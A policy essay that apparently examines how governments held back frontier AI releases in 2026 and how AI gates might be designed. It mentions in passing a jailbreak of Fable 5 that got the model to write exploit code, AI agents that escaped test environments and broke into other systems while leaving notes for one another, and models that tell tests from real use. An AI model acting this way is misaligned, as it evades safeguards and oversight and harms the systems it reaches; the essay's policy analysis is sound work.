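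On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, in the United States or abroad. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, says Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

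The letter warned that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The letter gave no evidence for this. Anthropic traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

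Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same code. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. If Anthropic's tests are right, the order did very little to limit anyone's ability to hack.

Officials may still have had reason to worry. Anthropic expects someone to eventually find a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Amazon's method was much narrower, but it appeared within days of the launch, and nobody could be sure what the next one would unlock. China's aviation regulator had reasoned similarly when it grounded the 737 MAX before anyone had explained the crashes.

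Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that recalling models over a single narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every company. But it also said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Accounts conflict on what officials did before the launch. In a Reuters report carried by iTnews, a person close to Anthropic said the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release. 9to5Mac cites an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to stop the release. The government published no decision that would settle the question.

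Some observers suspected a political motive. The administration had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and had not gone through a review by other departments because the law didn't require one (S&P Global, 2026). The restrictions on OpenAI later in June suggest that officials were worried about hacking in general, though they treated OpenAI more gently.

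### What changed before the models returned

Lutnick eased the order in stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, dated June 26, which let Anthropic's foreign employees and a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed unavailable to customers until July 1, the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls.

In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards. By Anthropic's account, CAISI found both extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were already that good, the new classifier can't be the whole reason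 the government changed its mind.

Anthropic also promised to look for and fix security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with officials on standards for future releases. It would also give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The order therefore gave officials a larger role in Anthropic's later releases, which may matter more than the 18 days.

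In his final letter, Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. California's DMV can also restrict a driverless-car company immediately, but the company can demand a hearing within 21 days.

### Is using a model an export?

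The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

It isn't clear that the law allows this use. Someone who uses Fable 5 sends questions to computers that Anthropic controls and gets answers back, but doesn't receive the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 in which remote use of software did not count as an export. Congress was also considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which would be largely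 unnecessary if the department already had that power.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department would succeed if it argued that access lets foreigners copy a model by "distillation", which means training another model on its answers. Under the rules, showing a foreigner in the United States the version of a program that runs on a computer doesn't count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

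A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Members of Congress had already asked for the order's legal and factual basis in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week after the lawsuit. A longer hold would have given a court more time to overturn it, as a court did with nine of the EPA's ten orders against new chemicals.

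### The request to hold GPT-5.6

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on June 24 that the US government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, reports that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology.

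The preview began on June 26. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the most capable version, Sol, had not reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI's framework therefore didn't require the hold, although the company said uncertainty about the tests was one of its own reasons for a phased release.

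OpenAI complied with the arrangement because it thought this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks. But it said that government control over access should not become the "long-term default", because such control kept the best tools from businesses and from people defending computer systems.

CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. Axios' *Scoop* on the launch quotes a White House official who disputed this: "No such permission is required or granted." The official said the company alone decides the timing and scope of a release.

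That was legally correct, since nobody had ordered OpenAI to do anything. But OpenAI would have found the request hard to refuse, because it came less than two weeks after a Commerce letter had taken the best models of OpenAI's main rival off the market. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew the government had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't cooperate.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on July 9. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after talking with officials and called the government's technical abilities impressive, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*. His account suggests the review did more than delay the launch. But he didn't list the changes, and he had good reason to praise officials who might review the next model.

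### A voluntary review with a secret threshold

Meanwhile, the White House was setting up a regular procedure. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May the government agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on May 21 but rejected the draft a few hours beforehand. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says some in the industry wanted 14 days. The version Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days.

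The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The public may have to wait more than 30 days, because the partners get access after the government does. The order keeps the testing process classified. It also says that these provisions do not authorise a mandatory licence or approval for releasing a model.

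Officials finished the detailed framework by their early-August deadline but didn't publish it. An official told Axios that the government didn't have to broadcast it to everyone just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

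Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who attended a briefing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models (those their developers keep private) with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. It leaves out open models, which is a large gap because anyone can download them and nobody can recall a downloaded model. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds that the exclusion seems to cover the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Some open-model developers also fear that customers will prefer products that appear to have government approval.

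One reported rule would go further than the summer's interventions by requiring the developer, during the review, to keep the model in a secure environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. The hold on GPT-5.6 restricted only customers, so it did not address internal incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's researchers later traced the break-in to early May, when AI agents in the company's own tests began leaving notes for one another.

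The secrecy makes the framework hard to evaluate. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group, argues that a rulebook meant to protect the public doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. There are good reasons to hide the test questions, since a model could learn the answers during training if they leaked, and a list of the attacks that most worry the NSA might help an attacker. Those reasons don't apply to counts of the models the government reviewed and the developers that changed or delayed a release afterwards. The EPA publishes similar counts for new chemicals, even though the applications contain trade secrets.

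CADE's *White House finalises voluntary AI hacking tests for frontier models* reports that the framework gives the government no authority to delay or prevent a release. There should therefore be no formal refusals, and a stop rate alone would be of little use here. A useful evaluation would compare what testers found with what the developer did next. Auditors with security clearance could make that comparison and publish a summary. Without a published summary, if a reviewed model later caused serious harm, the public couldn't tell whether the testers had missed the danger or the company had ignored their warning.

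### Which laws give a power to say no?

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators the clearest power to stop an AI model. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission can now evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also call for a provider to withdraw or recall a model.

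However, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval to launch a model. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that point. This threshold is public, unlike the NSA's, but crossing it only adds to the provider's duties. The model can stay on sale unless the Commission acts, much like a drug with accelerated approval.

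The Commission may soon test these powers. On December 4, 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission couldn't regulate the kind of testing that led to the break-ins, though it could still take a finished model off the market.

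American state laws rely mainly on disclosure:

| Law | In force | Main duties for large developers | Approval needed before release? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No |
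| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | No |

None of the three laws requires a developer to get permission before a launch, so no agency can withhold it. New York came closest with a bill, passed by its legislature in June 2025, that would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition. These laws can still influence a release. A company that publishes a safety framework and then ignores it risks a penalty, and an audit may lead executives to fix the problems it reveals.

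Members of Congress have proposed licensing systems and bans, but the White House has preferred promises from companies. At the end of September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a joint commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it. The Commerce Department's disputed export powers therefore remain the strongest tool the US government has used against a release.

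### Italy's block on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' personal data. It announced the order on March 31, 2023, and OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

The Garante objected that OpenAI had shown no legal basis for training its models on people's data and had no system for checking users' ages. It also cited a recent leak of some users' conversations and payment details. In April it published its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI explained its use of data more clearly, gave Europeans a way to object to that use and asked Italian users to confirm their age. ChatGPT returned on April 28, after four weeks.

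The Garante kept investigating after it let the service resume, and in December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. The block led to modest changes to privacy and age checks. The Garante didn't test whether the model was dangerous, which was outside its job.

Many Italians also got around Italy's ChatGPT ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools that hide a user's location. Such tools couldn't get around Commerce's order against Fable 5, because Anthropic switched the model off everywhere.

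### How long the holds lasted

| Hold | What the government used | Length | What the company changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Order under privacy law | 4 weeks | Privacy information, a way to object, an age check |
| Mythos 5, June 2026 | Export-control letter | 14 days before the first approved organisations could return | Commitments to the government |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Export-control letter | 18 days | A new classifier and the same commitments |
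| GPT-5.6, June–July 2026 | Request | 13 days of limited access | "Many changes", not listed |

All four holds were delays, and they were very short. By comparison, the Byron reactor waited nine months for its licence, and the 737 MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months.

Software is quicker to change, which partly explains the difference. Anthropic could train a new classifier in two weeks and apply it to every user at once, whereas Boeing had to rewire aircraft and airlines had to retrain pilots. The governments also asked for fairly limited changes. A regulator that wanted a developer to prove its model safe against universal jailbreaks would have had to wait much longer, perhaps indefinitely, since Anthropic doubts anyone can currently make a model completely resistant to them.

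The export controls kept Fable 5 off the market for 18 days, and even a delay that short can hurt a developer in such a close race. The voluntary review under the new federal framework will delay a release longer if the developer gives the government a finished model for the full 30 days.

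## Which lessons from other technologies carry over to AI?

If a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off everywhere at once, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. This gives a government that wants to stop the model an advantage that drug and aviation regulators lack. But most other differences between AI and earlier technologies make stopping a model harder.

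### What makes AI easier or harder to stop

Unlike a drug, which earns its maker almost nothing until a regulator approves it, an AI model is useful to its developer as soon as training ends, because employees can use it to write code and help build the next model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) predicted that companies would keep more of their best systems for internal use, since a company whose AI speeds up its research can pull further ahead of its rivals. Internal use makes AI harder to stop, because a company that is refused a public release still keeps much of the model's value.

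A gate can come earlier than release. Stix and colleagues found that rules on dangerous pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides often require risk assessments and limit who may handle the material inside an organisation. They also examined more than 20 existing and proposed AI laws in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could be read to include internal use in most of them.

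Published models are the hardest to stop because anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run it on their own equipment. Once a developer puts the weights online, no authority can find every copy, so the last useful gate comes before release, as with a gene drive. Theft of a private model's weights could cause the same problem.

Close rivals make it easier to stop one company's AI model, since customers can switch to another, as Cruise's passengers did. But they make it much harder to stop the whole technology, because every developer would have to stop at about the same time. A drug company can usually bear a delay of several months because its patent keeps copies off the market for years, but an AI developer has no such protection. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of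 China, and they are closer still to one another.

A regulator also learns less from testing an AI model than from testing a drug. A company tests a drug for a particular illness, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for systems whose abilities depend on their instructions and connected tools. A model can therefore fail at a dangerous task in testing and succeed after release, when someone finds better instructions.

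Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that leading AI models could often distinguish test conversations from real ones, though not as well as people could. Such a model might behave better in the test than in ordinary use. Drugs can't do this, but Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only then. It sold them for years before American regulators exposed the scheme in 2015. If a dangerous model passes its tests, a regulator has little basis for refusing it.

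AI's need for computing power makes it easier to stop. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing AI, reported that the most capable models cost over $100 million to train and projected a $1 billion model by 2027. A regulator therefore has few developers to watch, and could restrict their access to chips or data centres. But Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas a reactor under construction is easy to spot. Training methods also improve, so a fixed limit on computing power lets through more capable models each year.

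### What studies of restraint found

Three studies have looked for valuable technologies that people held back from developing or using. Matthijs Maas's essay for Verfassungsblog lists many short examples, and Korzekwa's summary for AI Impacts covers three technologies in more depth. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, examines six that attracted protests. Few of the stops happened at a formal gate:

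| Study | What it covers | Stops at a formal gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maas, Verfassungsblog | 16 groups of examples, from weaving to nuclear weapons | None clearly, though a Soviet committee ended a planned national computer network and a US military agency ended its own AI programme |
| Korzekwa | Solar geoengineering, nuclear power, vaccine trials that infect volunteers | Ethics boards held back the vaccine trials, and gates played a part in the other two |
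| Harrison | Geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, ozone-damaging gases, GM crops | Geoengineering tests and European approvals of GM crops |

Vaccine trials are the clearest example of a gate at work. In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers, which can test a vaccine faster than waiting for people to catch the disease. Ethics boards must approve research on people, and challenge trials have been rare. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way. Korzekwa estimates that challenge trials might have brought vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, so the gate may well have done more harm than good.

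Korzekwa thinks such gates hold partly because officials have more to fear from a bad approval than from a delay, and suggests considering similar boards for AI. Such boards would probably be stricter than a company's own managers, but they could be too cautious, as drug regulators sometimes are.

European governments stopped approving new GM crops in the late 1990s. Harrison estimates that protests raised the chance of that moratorium by 30 to 50 percentage points, and the chance of Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power by 10 to 30 points. These are personal judgements made after a few hours of research on each case. Harrison also looked for cases in which protest might have worked, so we can't infer from these cases how often protest works.

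Governments have stopped some automated systems too. Redden and colleagues, cited by Harrison, counted 61 that Western governments cancelled between 2011 and 2020, including systems for detecting fraud and recognising faces. Each was a single product with a narrow use, and cancelling it didn't stop anyone from building another.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, raises a broader objection in *The Coming Wave* (2023), arguing that technologies with uses throughout the economy have always spread in the end. The Ottoman Empire, for example, had no printing press of its own until 1727 but eventually adopted printing. On this view, a balloon experiment is a poor guide to AI. Harrison replies that a delay can be valuable even if the technology spreads later, and that a handful of large companies build frontier AI, whereas individual inventors developed printing and the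 telephone. This is a good argument that governments could slow AI, but it doesn't show that they could halt it for good.

According to Maas, restraint was easier in the past when development took a long time and produced nothing profitable along the way, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked the technology. In 2022, Maas thought these conditions were weak or absent for AI. The first two are still missing, since several developers sell their current models while working on the next ones. But public opinion has changed. Johnson describes a broad voter backlash against AI in the American elections of November 2026.

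AI may also need a stricter gate than earlier technologies did. Korzekwa notes that two nuclear plants are roughly twice as worrying as one, but that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, regulation as effective as nuclear regulation wouldn't be enough.

### Gradual release, approval or a ban

OpenAI has argued that gradual release is itself a safety measure. In its 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, it said that society needs time to adapt to increasingly powerful systems, and that developers learn things from real use that they can't learn in a laboratory. Gradual release works for harms that appear early and that a company can reverse. It offers less protection against a rare catastrophe, and none against an accident before release.

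By November 2026 OpenAI had also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary on the essay, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Whether that criticism is fair depends on who judges the safeguards and whether they can stop a developer from proceeding.

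Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, proposed "if-then commitments" in 2024. A company promises that if a model gains a certain dangerous ability, the company will either have a certain safeguard in place or pause. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the company would have to make sure that customers couldn't easily get that help. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on the rule. The weakness is that a company can withdraw its promise, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

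A licensing law would be harder to withdraw. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examined whether drug-style approval would suit frontier models and found several problems. The product is hard to define, and the possible harms are too uncertain for anyone to assign them reliable probabilities. Harm can also spread beyond the people who use a model, and several companies may share in building and deploying it. They concluded that better tests and experience with other AI rules could solve some of these problems.

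*Certified Safe* is more optimistic and bases its scheme on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer planning to use more than a set amount of computing power would need permission before training, and would have to estimate the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator would list its requirements and the developer would plan an experiment to test each one. The developer could release the model only once it met them all. The paper acknowledges that a company might use a model internally without permission, and that reliable experiments will be hard to design.

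Aviation's safety record is a reason to use staged approval for AI, but aviation regulators failed to catch the flaws in the 737 MAX's software, which Boeing changed late in development. AI developers also change models after release, so regulators would have to specify which changes require a new approval.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also used the FAA as a model in June 2026. He proposed letting the government block a release because of four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could make the other three worse. By November he had a broader proposal. According to Parekh, it would also let the government or licensed testers block internal training, and would bar the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not kept up with their abilities.

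Amodei prefers such pauses to a cap on computing power for AI research because they reward developers for making their technology safer. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested letting a federal AI centre decide when a pause is warranted. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed the rules, and Mowshowitz agrees. But Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great and that developers can make it safe.

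Supporters of a ban think checkpoints would not stop AI developers from racing. According to the magazine Reason, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop, not just slow down.

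Häggström is especially scornful of Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. If AI becomes dangerous after six more generations, as Häggström supposes, these waits would add only 12 weeks in total. The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would add about 12 to 18 months.

A pause on development wouldn't have to take existing AI away from people. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could temporarily require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training. Bans can last for decades. Austria's has kept nuclear power out of the country since 1978, far longer than any AI gate has held back a model, but it applied to only one small country, and others went on building reactors.

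In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting AI companies set the pace at all, accepting that Amodei's concern is genuine but arguing that his proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares outside evaluators working inside AI companies to the officials whom regulators place in banks. Karpf replies that this works in banking only because the government requires it, and that evaluators who earn a fraction of what company staff earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company. The pollution experiment in Gujarat supports the worry about who pays inspectors. Amodei's later proposal to require evaluators by law would answer part of the objection but would not address their pay.

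Strict rules could also protect established companies, which can more easily afford lawyers and tests. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's framework would exempt developers below certain limits on computing power and size, including one of $500 million in AI revenue. But Lawfare notes that start-ups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the burden. A gate would also delay useful models, as drug approval delays useful medicines.

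### Designing an AI gate

Fairly strong evidence supports a default of no. A failed trial usually ends an unapproved drug, but Makena, which was already approved, stayed on sale for years after a failed trial. For AI, a default of no would prevent a developer from beginning the next stage until the regulator approved it, however long that took. This default achieves much less if an interested party can override it, as the Pentagon does when it certifies its own weapons.

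The evidence for thresholds fixed in advance is mixed. In experiments, managers stopped more failing products when they had to follow a rule someone else set. But England's tremor limit didn't prevent a larger tremor, and the Pentagon's cost limit penalised the Army for buying fewer shells. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft under which the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Someone would have to predict that harm before release, so a threshold based on a test result, such as whether a model can break into a well-protected browser, would be easier to apply.

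The Gujarat experiment gives good support for using an independent decision-maker to get honest evidence. The evidence that outsiders also make better decisions is weaker, since a new decision-maker may share the previous one's optimism. An AI regulator would also need to be independent of politicians, because some observers suspected a political motive behind the order against Fable 5.

The case for gates before training and internal use rests mainly on reasoning and on incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in, which a release gate could not have prevented. Reactor licensing also showed the drawbacks of deciding late. But before training there is no model to test, so a regulator could judge only the developer's security, plans and forecasts, and would need another gate before internal use to consider test results. No government has run such a system for AI, so there is no record of how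 well it works.

The logical case for rules that bind all rivals is strong, but the evidence is limited. Competition contributed to Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause, and to lenient emissions tests in New York. The best example of joint restraint is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to cut CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer. But conditions were unusually favourable. Harrison reports that the United States stood to gain about $3.5 trillion at a cost of $21 billion even if it acted alone, and that the chemical company DuPont expected to profit from substitutes. AI developers, unlike DuPont, have no obvious substitute to sell.

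Companies may be unable to arrange a joint slowdown themselves. Amodei (2026) warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. An American law could solve that problem for American developers. But if they are only six to twelve months ahead of China, a pause longer than that would erase their lead unless China also slowed down.
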